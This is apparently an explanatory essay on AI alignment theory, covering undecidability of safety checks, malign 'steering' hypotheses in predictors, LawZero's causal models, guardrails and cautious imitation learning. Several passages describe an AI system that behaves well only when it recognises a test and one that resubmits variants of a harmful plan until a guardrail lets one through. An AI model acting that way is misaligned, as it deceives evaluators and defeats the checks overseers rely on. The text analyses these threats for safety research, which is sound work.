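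The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this question in every case. Suppose we had a test for the property. We could then write a program that runs the given computation and, if it stops, goes on to show the behavior the test is meant to detect. Testing this program would tell us whether the computation stops, so a test that works for every program cannot exist.

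In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies the idea to a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs that an AI assistant has written. One program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

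A forecasting program can use the same trick and still always answer on time. In the bread shop, the steering hypothesis copied a good predictor until the owner trusted it. A variant could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture for one second a day, copy the good predictor in the meantime, and start steering the owner only if it found one. A limit on the time per forecast would not exclude this variant, and a test would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether it ever steers the owner.

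Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, so it does not strictly cover the definition of a malign hypothesis, which also refers to a planner inside the program. The limit still applies, because the planner in this variant can choose a forecast only if the search succeeds.

Pérez-Acle points out that watching a program can prove a violation, such as opening a safe, but a thousand uneventful steps prove nothing about the next one. Using a capable AI system to check the program does not help much. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a system cannot be accurate, trusted, and a human-level reasoner all at once when checking whether programs enter harmful states.

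Designers could avoid having to judge every program by admitting only hypotheses that come with a proof of harmlessness, and accept the loss of some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable rulebook of n bits for certifying programs as harmless leaves out a harmless program of about n bits. This program checks whether the rulebook certifies it and misbehaves only if it does. A reliable rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program never misbehaves but is never admitted. The example is contrived, and such obstacles were not typical in his simulations with 2.2 million random programs. He also shows that a checkable list is enough if it contains everything that must be admitted and nothing that must be refused. For a model class, the list would have to include a good model of people and no malign hypotheses.

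Limits on running time and input length make every program checkable in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that a neural network of fixed size always finishes, so a checker could try every input. If the input is 1,000 bits long, that takes about 10³⁰¹ trials. Pérez-Acle proves that no general shortcut exists, because a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs.

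Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties and joining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This is a restriction on form that a computer can enforce. Harmless parts can still combine into a harmful whole. A model of the shop's customers, a model of how its owner reacts to forecasts and a routine that compares options are each harmless, but together they make the steering hypothesis. The restriction therefore has to cover the connections as well as the parts.

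### What LawZero's definition blocks

LawZero's causal models are the most fully specified attempt to govern the connections. In the definition that Bengio and colleagues give in their 2026 paper, a causal model assigns an equation to every statement v that can be true or false:

v = f_v(pa_v, η_v)

Here pa_v is a finite list of other statements, the causal parents of v, and η_v is a finite number of fair coin tosses. The function f_v, called the mechanism, turns the parents and the tosses into "true" or "false". For example, v might be "the shop sells more than 45 loaves on 3 May", with "3 May is the day before a holiday" as its only parent. With two coin tosses, the mechanism could make v true before a holiday unless both tosses are tails, and true on other days only if both are heads. The probability of v is then three quarters before a holiday and one quarter on other days. This mechanism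 is a table of eight rows, one for each combination of values of the parent and the two tosses.

Four steps in constructing the steering hypothesis depend on the model class. A planner picks the forecast that leads to the largest order, its choice becomes the output, a test checks whether the owner is following the forecasts, and a branch switches to the planner if he is. The definition's rules affect these steps as follows.

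| Rule | Step affected | What the class still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement has finitely many parents | None | A long history can reach a mechanism through intermediate statements |
| Every statement has a mechanism, and the learner computes predictions from all models in the same way | Making the planner's choice the output | The planner's choice can become a claim about sales |
| A predictor's published forecasts cannot cause the data it learned from | The test | The test can fail throughout the data and succeed later |
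| Causes cannot come after their effects | Picking a forecast by its consequences | The planner can predict the consequences from earlier events |

No rule affects the branch, because a mechanism is a table and any table can give different results for different parents.

The second rule limits steering the most. A causal model cannot contain the instruction "report 50". It can only imply that customers will buy 50 loaves, which has to fit whatever else the model implies about the customers, such as how many of them are away. To stay consistent, a steering hypothesis would have to alter those implications too, and each alteration takes bits. The rule therefore increases the number of bits steering requires but does not rule it out.

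The rule about published forecasts weakens with each new generation of the predictor. It stops a predictor's forecasts from causing the data in its own training set, but an earlier predictor's forecasts may have caused some of those data. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed effects of one predictor's answers to the next one's dataset. To explain the enlarged dataset, the next predictor needs a model of how people react to forecasts, and the planner needs the same model to compare possible reports.

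### Where a planner can still sit

The most obvious place for an agent is inside a mechanism. By definition, a mechanism can have only finitely many inputs, but it can be a complex function of them. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues allow a theory to specify the parameters of a trained predictor as a mechanism. They call this a last resort, because such a theory is long and the prior gives more weight to shorter ones. For some data, though, there may be no workable alternative. The shortest good account of a chess program's moves could well include the network that chooses them, and researchers have found that one such network considers future moves.

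The program that returns a mechanism for each statement could also contain a planner. The definition doesn't limit what this program computes before it returns a mechanism. Given the statement "the new dam fails within ten years", it could predict what the dam's owners will do if they believe the dam is safe, and then return the mechanism "always false", which has no parents and is about as simple as a mechanism can be.

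The requirement that future statements share their mechanisms with past ones is meant to make the same laws govern similar events, which should prevent this. But its formal version requires only that some past statement have the identical mechanism. "Always false" is a suitable mechanism for any past statement that was bound to be false, so a model could reuse it for the dam. The designers would have to add a rule about which past statements count as similar.

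The third place a planner can be is in a statement's name. LawZero's language includes mathematics and code, so "program P prints 50 when its input is x" is a legitimate statement that is either true or false. If P is a planner, a statement about sales can have this mathematical fact as its only parent. The planner is then in the parent's name, not in the mechanism or the program that wrote the mechanism. This is equivalent to Python's exec command, which runs code supplied as text.

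### The price of simple mechanisms

A designer could respond by allowing each mechanism at most two parents, but this rule alone excludes nothing, because engineers can build any finite circuit from one kind of two-input gate. A network of small mechanisms can therefore replace any large one, with an extra statement for each gate's result. A planner with seven million gates would become roughly seven million statements with two parents each.

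The rule is a real restriction only if the designer also bans these extra statements, for example by requiring that people be able to observe whether each statement in the model is true. The class then loses some ordinary explanations. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and each member independently is equally likely to vote either way. A mechanism with all three votes as parents predicts every decision exactly. A mechanism with only two of them predicts the decision with certainty when those two members agree, but no better than chance when they differ, which is half the time. It therefore loses half a bit per decision on average.

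The ban would also remove beliefs, intentions and plans, which nobody observes directly. Bengio and colleagues list these among the unobservable statements whose probability the predictor should infer. They also let a model explain many of a person's actions with a single cause. Without them, a model of a fraudulent accountant would need a separate explanation for every false entry.

### Templates for people

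Instead of simplifying every mechanism, the designer could keep unobservable goals but allow people to choose only in a fixed way. The most common template is noisily rational choice. A person in situation s picks option a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βV(a, s)) / Σ exp(βV(a′, s))

where V(a, s) is the value of the option to that person and the sum runs over all the options a′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the choice of the best one approaches certainty. If someone has two options, one worth £20 more than the other, and β is 0.1 per pound, the person picks the better one 88 per cent of the time.

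The template also works in reverse, from actions to goals. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people infer one another's goals by inverse planning, asking what goal would have made the observed actions a sensible plan. In Bayesian terms, each possible goal gains weight in proportion to the probability that a person with that goal would have acted this way.

According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), noisy rationality has improved the fit to several sets of human data, but it can fail because people's mistakes are often systematic. Someone may want to save money but overspend every weekend. Because noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, enough of these weekends would lead to the conclusion that this person doesn't want to save.

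### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

Even if a template has a place for the person's goal, the designer could not filter out malign agents by rejecting every hypothesis in which somebody's goal is to influence the reader of the forecast. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result shows why.

A person can be modeled as a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner turns it into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does. An observer who knows the entire policy still has to work out which planner and reward function produced it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return the policy regardless.

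One would expect a preference for simple explanations to remove such absurd answers. But three of them are about as simple as an explanation of the policy can be. A swindler who cheats his neighbours, for example, could be someone who

- wants nothing and simply follows the policy;
- gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the larger reward;
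- gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the smaller reward.

Each description needs little more than the policy itself. The sensible description, that he wants money and is good at getting it, has to produce the same policy and also separate his desires from his skills and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex. They also show that the opposite description, that he hates money and is bad at avoiding it, is about as complex as the sensible one. In the formula for noisily rational choice, the opposite description reverses the signs of both β and V, so their product and every probability stay the same.

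The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that it is false in some languages. It matters mainly for machines that infer people's goals in order to serve them. A predictor that only forecasts what the swindler will do can use any of these descriptions, because they all imply the same actions.

However, this ambiguity makes a filter ineffective. If it rejects the description in which the swindler wants to deceive, the same behaviour can enter the class under a description in which he wants nothing. Requiring β to be positive rules out the description with the signs of β and V reversed, but not the others. Setting V(a, s) = log π(a | s)/β makes the template reproduce any policy π that gives every option a nonzero probability, so a template with an unrestricted value function excludes almost nothing. The designer has to restrict what people can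 value, how far ahead they look or what they know.

### Four schemers

We can test such restrictions by checking whether the class can still represent real people and systems that scheme. The table compares three restrictions on four cases. "Simple mechanisms" means at most two observable parents, and "no access" means that no modelled agent can react to the predictor's forecasts.

| Case | Simple mechanisms | Short horizon | No access |
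|---|---|---|---|
| Con artist | Only familiar tricks | Looks honest until the end | Fits |
| Intelligence service | When it lies, but not what it claims | Misses the build-up | Fits, unless it reads the forecasts |
| Traders who read the forecast | Fits a steady reaction | Fits most of them | Does not fit |
| AI system that misleads its evaluators | Only known signs of a test | Looks safe until deployment | Misses attempts to get past a guardrail |

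A con artist borrows £20 from a neighbour three times, repays it each time, then borrows £2,000 and disappears. Suppose the model class contains honest borrowers, for whom repaying is worth £20 more than keeping the money, and swindlers, for whom it is worth £20 less. Neither looks beyond the current loan. With β at 0.1 per pound, an honest borrower repays 88 per cent of the time and a swindler 12 per cent. If one borrower in ten is a swindler, three repayments cut the probability that he is a swindler from 10 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. A swindler who looks ahead to the £2,000 would almost certainly repay the small loans. If the class contains swindlers of this kind instead, the same repayments raise the probability slightly, from 10 per cent to 14 per cent.

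The short horizon thus removes the real schemer but not the bread shop's steering hypothesis. That hypothesis works without long-range planning, because its trigger is part of its code and its planner covers only the next order.

An intelligence service uses a double agent to pass the enemy 19 accurate but unimportant documents, then a false one about where a fleet will land. A simple mechanism can capture the timing of the lie, since a source may be more likely to lie when the matter is important and nobody can check in time. But it can't predict which harbour the false document names. If there are 16 plausible harbours, giving each the same probability results in a loss of 4 bits. A model that works out which claims would draw the enemy's troops away might narrow the choice to two harbours, reducing the loss to 1 bit. The 3-bit difference is small when averaged over 20 documents, but it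 all comes from the document that matters most. The better model contains a planner that compares reports by their effect on a reader.

Suppose a share has a 60 per cent chance of rising during the day if none of the traders reads the forecast. Traders who read it buy early and push up the opening price, which lowers that chance by one point for each point the forecast is above 50. Publishing a forecast of 60 per cent would therefore lower the chance to 50 and make the forecast wrong, while a forecast of 55 would be consistent because it would lower the chance to 55. A model class without access to forecasts could learn a steady correction from experience by treating the readers' effect as a fixed part of the environment, but its predictions would go wrong whenever the number of readers or their habits changed.

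Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if the forecast had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once. The answer is 60 per cent, which is correct but of little use to someone who intends to publish the forecast. They warn that if the supposition contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

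Denying access would not exclude steering either, because the class still has to model people who read newspapers and brokers' reports. A planner can use that model to predict how someone will react to a forecast, without referring to the predictor.

The AI system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. With a short horizon, it looks safe for the same reason that the con artist looks honest. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A simple mechanism could list known signs of a test, but evaluators change their tests, and the system may detect unlisted signs.

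If the predictor serves as a guardrail, the system can also react to its verdicts. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1 per cent of harmful proposals, and its errors are independent. A system that submits 100 versions of the same harmful plan then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A model class in which no agent can react to the predictor's output cannot represent this strategy, so a predictor using that class would treat the version that passed as an ordinary proposal.

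### Schemers in the world but not in the output

The class therefore needs planners that deceive, wait and react to forecasts. A designer might still allow them as modelled agents without letting them control the output. Type systems in programming languages are a precedent. They check from the code alone that a program never makes certain errors, such as adding a number to a name. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the check concerns the form of the code and rejects some harmless programs along with the faulty ones.

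In a typed language for hypotheses, forecasts could have their own type, which only a fixed output routine can handle. Planners could appear only in an agent template with slots for the agent's options, information and goal, and the options would have to be acts in the world, including claims. A hypothesis could still model the intelligence service choosing among 16 false documents, because a document is a claim, but the forecast of where the fleet will land would come from the model of the fleet. The construction of the steering hypothesis would fail at its first step, because no hypothesis could give a planner a list of forecasts.

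This is better than banning planners whose options are reports, which would have excluded the service. It works only if the rest of the language is too weak to express a planner outside the template. Ordinary mechanisms could not include arbitrary code, and the language could not include mathematical statements about what a program prints. A chess engine could enter the class as an agent whose options are moves. But a language model with 70 billion parameters neither fits the template nor counts as a simple mechanism, so the class would be misspecified for much of the text that AI systems write.

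Even a perfectly enforced template leaves a gap, which follows from the need to represent real schemers.

1. Some people act in order to influence those who read the forecast. A trader might buy shares today to raise tomorrow's forecast and sell to the people who believe it.
2. A class that explains her must contain a hypothesis in which an agent compares acts by their effect on the forecast's readers, and in which her act changes the forecast.
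3. The designer cannot know in advance who will do this, when or why. The template must therefore accept other names, dates and goals.
4. Some of the resulting hypotheses describe a schemer who does not exist and who will supposedly act only after the readers have come to trust the forecasts.
5. Until then, such a hypothesis fits the data as well as the intended one. After that, a planner shapes its forecasts for their effect on the readers, so it is malign.

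No rule about form can exclude the invented schemer and keep the real one, because the two hypotheses have the same form and differ only in whether the schemer exists. The designer could supply a list of known schemers, but the class would then be misspecified for new ones. Denying all agents access to forecasts would exclude both hypotheses, but it would also exclude the traders and the AI system that probes its guardrail.

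Premise 3 therefore still holds in a weaker form for data that include people who react to forecasts. In a well-typed class, a planner can steer the reader only through a false story about someone in the world. The story takes extra bits and may conflict with other data. People can also sometimes check it. If a forecast of 50 loaves depends on a hotel that will supposedly buy ten, the shop's owner can telephone the hotel. Nobody can check a share price forecast this way if it depends on an anonymous buyer.

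## Keeping a universal class and limiting the harm

Restrictions on form can't exclude every malign hypothesis, so designers can instead keep such hypotheses in the class and try to make them harmless. This means rejecting premise 4. One approach, used in LawZero's 2026 safety theorem, is to control how a neural network learns to approximate the posterior. An older method leaves the posterior alone and changes how the learner acts on it.

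### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose a hospital trains a network to estimate how likely two drugs are to harm a patient who takes both. Two versions of the network fit the medical records equally well. The hospital tries each for a month and keeps the one that draws fewer complaints from doctors. The hospital has then selected the network for its effect on people, even though nobody gave it a goal, and a version that confirmed the doctors' opinions would have had an advantage.

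Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection. In consequence-invariant training, the effects of people using the answers must not influence the training objective, the rule for updating the network or the choice between saved versions. The ban covers predicted effects as well as observed ones, and it applies even when the intentions are good. The hospital could not choose a version because it led to fewer deaths, although it could train the network to predict deaths.

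The formal condition uses the relabellings σ from the earlier condition on predictors, which leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If J(Q) is the training loss of a predictor Q, and ν gives the probability of each training step, then

J(Q) = J(σQ) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Swapping two futures that the prior treats alike must therefore not change a predictor's score or the chance that training moves towards that predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to test from a network's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal ban needs more work. The informal ban is easier to enforce, because an auditor can read the training code and the records of how developers chose between versions.

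The guardrail, which is separate from the predictor, does take consequences into account. For each answer, it calculates how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that harm. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent raises the log-odds by 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold it.

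### Loss bands

Perfect training would reproduce the posterior exactly, but real training stops short of that, and the resulting network might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, A_safe, compared with never answering.

They sort predictors into loss bands, so that all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior as measured by J. Each band has a dangerous fraction, which is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks in that band. Training may increase this fraction, and the factor by which it does so is the enrichment. If R is the largest dangerous fraction in any band and C is an upper limit on enrichment in every band at every step, the theorem states that

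probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Loss band | Dangerous fraction at the start | Enrichment | Dangerous fraction after training | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 10⁻¹¹ | 5% |
| Middle | 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 15% |
| Low | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 80% |

We find the overall probability by multiplying each band's dangerous fraction after training by its share of the runs and adding the results, which gives about one in ten million. The theorem gives one in a million, because it combines the largest fraction, from the middle band, with the largest enrichment, from the low band. An appendix to the paper proves a sharper version that treats each band separately.

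### Rarity and enrichment

The proof consists only of this addition, and it is sound. But the theorem doesn't give values for R or C, and it requires only that C be finite. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the case for safety depends on their informal arguments that both are small.

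They argue that malign predictors are rare because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to let through about 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

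A planner, however, would make the errors dependent, because one goal can produce all 10,000. The steering instruction for the bread shop took about 70 bits, and random bits match a given 70-bit string with a probability of about 10⁻²¹. A network's parameters are not a string of instructions, so this figure doesn't estimate how common dangerous networks are, but it does show that counting each error separately can make them look rarer than they are by thousands of orders of magnitude.

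The appendix replaces independence with a geometric argument. Suppose the networks in a band can depart from the posterior in 10,000 independent directions, and 100 of these affect the harm. If the overall departure is equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 account for 1 per cent of its squared size on average, and the probability that they account for at least 5 per cent is below 10⁻⁸⁹. Bengio and colleagues warn that this advantage can collapse if harmful departures lie along directions that the loss barely penalises. The loss might barely penalise a planner that deviates on only a few questions, which is one reason they require training to give real weight to safety questions.

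On enrichment, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident, through features such as gradients that happen to be correlated with danger. This is a good reason to avoid reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, where the signal would be direct, but a weaker reason to expect a small C. Every network in a low band predicts human planners well, and gradient descent might favour networks that reuse one general planning routine, perhaps even to choose their own outputs, though nobody has measured whether it does.

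Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but they acknowledge that finding none would not confirm it. Confirming a fraction of one in a billion by random sampling would take billions of networks from each band, and a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well enough to fall in a low-loss band.

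The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about enrichment. As training brings the network closer to the posterior, the danger of using the network approaches the danger of using the posterior. This result does not cover networks partway through training, and it is reassuring only if the posterior is safe.

### When the posterior is at fault

The theorem limits harmful departures from the posterior. If a malign hypothesis controls the posterior, training that follows it faithfully will reproduce the malign forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the posterior, with its own guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of harm by at most A_safe over the whole period of use.

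They say that developers must check or assume this for each deployment, because individually acceptable risks can add up. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would release ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4. If the increases add, the log-odds rise by 4 and the probability of harm rises from 1 to 36 per cent.

A deeper difficulty is that the definition of danger takes the probability of harm from the posterior, not from the true process. Suppose the hospital's predictor is about to announce that two drugs are safe together. According to the intended hypothesis, which is correct, the announcement would raise the probability of a death from 1 to 30 per cent. A malign hypothesis whose planner wants the announcement released puts the probability at 1 per cent with or without the announcement.

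| Weight of malign hypothesis | Posterior probability of a death after release | Rise in log-odds | Guardrail at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.97% | 3.75 | Withholds |
| 50% | 15.5% | 2.90 | Withholds |
| 90% | 3.9% | 1.39 | Withholds |
| 99% | 1.29% | 0.26 | Releases |

The guardrail resists malign hypotheses well while they are in the minority. In this example, the malign hypothesis needs about 98 per cent of the weight to get the announcement released. But in the last row, if the announcement is the only release and A_safe is 0.5, the posterior's estimate of the added risk is within the limit. The assumption that the posterior's guardrail is adequate therefore holds, even though the true probability of a death is 30 per cent.

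Bengio and colleagues respond to this worry in three places. In their replies to objections, they consider "a posterior explaining the data through a hidden strategic actor" and answer that sustained harm would still take a coordinated pattern of deviations, which is rare in every loss band. This answer works against a network that gives such an actor more weight than the posterior does. It doesn't work if the posterior itself gives the actor that weight, because the network can then do the same without deviating from the posterior.

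Elsewhere, they appeal to the neutrality of the prior. They expect that under a broad prior favouring short descriptions, mechanisms that could support a difficult harm will occupy a small part of the space of models. That is plausible, but accurate models of people also occupy a small part of it. Data rule out nearly all other models, so the risk depends on the ratio of malign to intended hypotheses among those that remain.

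Their third answer is that a posterior containing a malicious agent would predict the agent's harm, and asking for explanations would reveal it. This works for the bread shop's dishonest wholesaler, but not for a planner that also chooses the answers about harm.

Asking for explanations could work better if the questions were about the hypotheses themselves. Although a malign hypothesis determines its own forecasts, its weight comes from Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues say that their query language could be extended to cover causal models. Developers could then ask which models have the most weight and read their code. But they would still have to recognise a planner in what might be a very long program, and the network only approximates the weights.

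None of these answers limits the weight of malign hypotheses in the posterior, which is needed to meet the objection. The limit would not need to be strict. The Kraft bound with a ten-bit wrapper keeps the weight of additions to good predictors below 0.1 per cent (the first row of the table). Where its conditions hold, this bound would supply the limit that the theorem lacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and treat whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question.

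### Acting only where hypotheses agree

A malign hypothesis with 99 per cent of the weight controls a weighted average of predictions, but a learner can use its hypotheses in other ways. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers a machine that imitates a person in a setting where one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. The imitator acts by itself only to the extent that its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the person.

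Suppose it imitates a hospital pharmacist who approves, changes or refuses prescriptions. Each hypothesis is a model of how she decides. For each prescription, the imitator does the following:

1. It weights the models by Bayes' rule, using only decisions that the pharmacist made herself.
2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models above it. (This α is unrelated to the guardrail's threshold.)
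3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns.
4. It takes each action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and it uses the remainder as the probability of asking the pharmacist.

Suppose a malign model copies the faithful one for years, so the imitator sees no difference to ask about, and then a prescription for a fatal dose arrives.

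| Model or rule | Weight | Approve | Change | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful model | 1% | 1% | 9% | 90% | |
| Malign model | 99% | 97% | 2% | 1% | |
| Average of the two | | 96% | 2% | 2% | |
| Lowest of the two | | 1% | 2% | 1% | 96% |

An imitator that averaged the models' probabilities would almost certainly approve the dose, while one that takes the lowest probabilities almost certainly asks the pharmacist. If the pharmacist refuses the prescription, the odds in favour of the malign model drop from 99:1 to about 1.1:1.

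As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the pharmacist would be to take it herself. Including the times it asks her, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times hers, where θ is the probability of asking. If θ stays below 0.001 for a hundred steps, no sequence of events over those steps becomes more than about 1.1 times as likely as it would have been with her in charge. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for settings where the effect of an action doesn't depend on who took it. An event that would be unlikely enough with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator, although their bound tightens slowly.

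This answers premise 4 without requiring malign hypotheses to have little weight. It requires instead that the true hypothesis not have too little.

### What the questions cost

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that questions become less frequent. If w is the prior weight of the true model and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

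E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

A finite sum of cubes doesn't limit the total number of questions. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking. But it would have asked at only about 0.2 per cent of those steps, and that rate would keep falling.

They also prove that the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A designer therefore wants α to be far below w, but making α ten times smaller makes the bound on questions a thousand times larger. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe, that fourth power alone is about 10¹²⁰.

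In the paper's experiment, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the bound allows. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency by setting four yes-or-no features for each recommendation. It had 531,441 models of the agent to choose from, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. With equal prior weights, the formula allows a sum of cubes of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions, or about 4 per cent of the number of recommendations the clients would be expected to need, and no client quit. A few hundred answers were enough to tell the models apart because they disagreed about ordinary recommendations.

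Models that wait before departing from the true one can make the imitator ask more questions. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many models each differ from the true one at a single step, and no two at the same step. If α is one in a million, the imitator can keep up to a million equally weighted models, which could make it ask a question every day for a million days. The patients would be safe, but answering the questions would take all of the pharmacist's time.

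A long initial period of questions would usually help by raising the true model's weight, which permits a larger α. Cohen and colleagues note that it helps less if most models behave very similarly during that period, as malign models with a delayed trigger do. The length penalty can help exclude such models. If the true model ends up with most of the weight, α can be one in a million. A malign model that takes 70 more bits to describe than the true model has only about 10⁻²¹ of its weight, so it is dropped and can neither influence an action nor cause a question.

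All of this depends on the true model being in the class, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many contexts. In the delivery app example, where the true model was missing, the malign planner overtook the best harmless model after about 870 choices and kept pulling ahead. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, a model drops out when it is about 46.5 bits behind, which would happen to the best harmless model around choice 970. The planner would then be the only model left, so the imitator would find no disagreement to ask about. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator would still avoid bad events if the best approximation in the class did, but they leave this to future research.

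The method also needs someone who can answer its questions. A pharmacist can decide what to do about a prescription today, but nobody can tell a guardrail whether a dam will fail within ten years. Instead of asking, a guardrail could use the highest estimate of harm among its leading hypotheses. A single hypothesis that overestimates the harm could then block a safe action, and the guardrail would get no answer that could rule that hypothesis out.

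Taking the lowest probability also helps when another system searches for ways to exploit the predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine agents that learn to maximise a reward but are penalised for departing from a predictor's forecast of trusted behaviour. They argue that this penalty is unreliable when the predictor is a Bayesian imitator, and they propose the alternative principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose one of the imitator's hypotheses has a weight of 1/1,024 and is certain that the trusted person would take some harmful action. The imitator's average then gives that action a probability of at least 1/1,024, so the agent's penalty for taking it is at most ten bits. A weight that is negligible to someone who only reads the forecast may therefore be large enough for an optimising agent to exploit.

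### Whether imitation is safe anyway

Asking questions may be unnecessary if ordinary imitation is safe enough. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they did. Taking control and letting humanity die out would therefore make an imitator easy to distinguish from a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

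Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a planner inside the imitator taking over its output. One argument starts from the fact that an imitator of people must be able to reason from goals to actions. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of actions and a model of their effects. When an imitator works out how a manager would buy computers, the routine's actions are emails that the manager could send. The resulting plan is only a set of values in the computer's memory, and nothing sends the emails. The routine would be dangerous if its options were the imitator's own outputs, but predicting the manager gives no reason to run it that way. A universal class still contains a program that runs it that way, so the reply concerns which hypotheses a learner will favour, not which ones the class contains.

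Another of the six concerns a planner that imitates faithfully during training in order to act freely later. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must contain a part that computes what a person would do. During training, the planner is useful only for passing on that part's output, which is a trivial task. They expect training to replace the planner with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. This goes further than the length penalty, because a Bayesian learner leaves the relative weights of two equally accurate hypotheses unchanged, while training can dismantle a part that does nothing useful. They admit that the argument is not conclusive. A planner with almost no effect on the training outputs might also receive almost no correction.

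Cohen and Hutter also consider Christiano's simulated civilisations, which guess what data a predictor is looking at and broadcast it. Any such guess samples from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter propose a rival hypothesis that samples from the same distribution directly, without the civilisation. Both hypotheses need the same number of bits to pick out our world and the location of the data, so they expect the one without the civilisation to be simpler. The comparison depends on whether it takes more bits to define "important and exploitable" directly or to specify a universe whose inhabitants would work out the definition themselves. Xu's estimate of 16 bytes for such a universe would favour the hypothesis with the civilisation. Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligence alone would not lead the inhabitants to attempt such a scheme. They would also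 have to be willing to commit the resources and never find out whether it had worked.

Some readers of the main argument object that nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so human data can't show what people would do if they had it. Others reply that many imitators would exist at once and that none would become all-powerful overnight. The conclusion also covers only extinction, and a perfect imitator of a swindler would still commit fraud.

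A more serious problem is that an imitator can be good in general and still fail on a particular occasion, such as when a steering hypothesis reaches its trigger. The 2022 algorithm addresses this case directly but has to ask questions to do so. The 2025 argument gives reasons to think such a failure is unlikely but doesn't bound its probability.

The argument also depends on who produced the data. One of the six scenarios has an imitator continue a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator would write what a human author would write, and that no human author knows a plan that would work. This answer no longer applies if the most likely author of the next page is a capable AI system.
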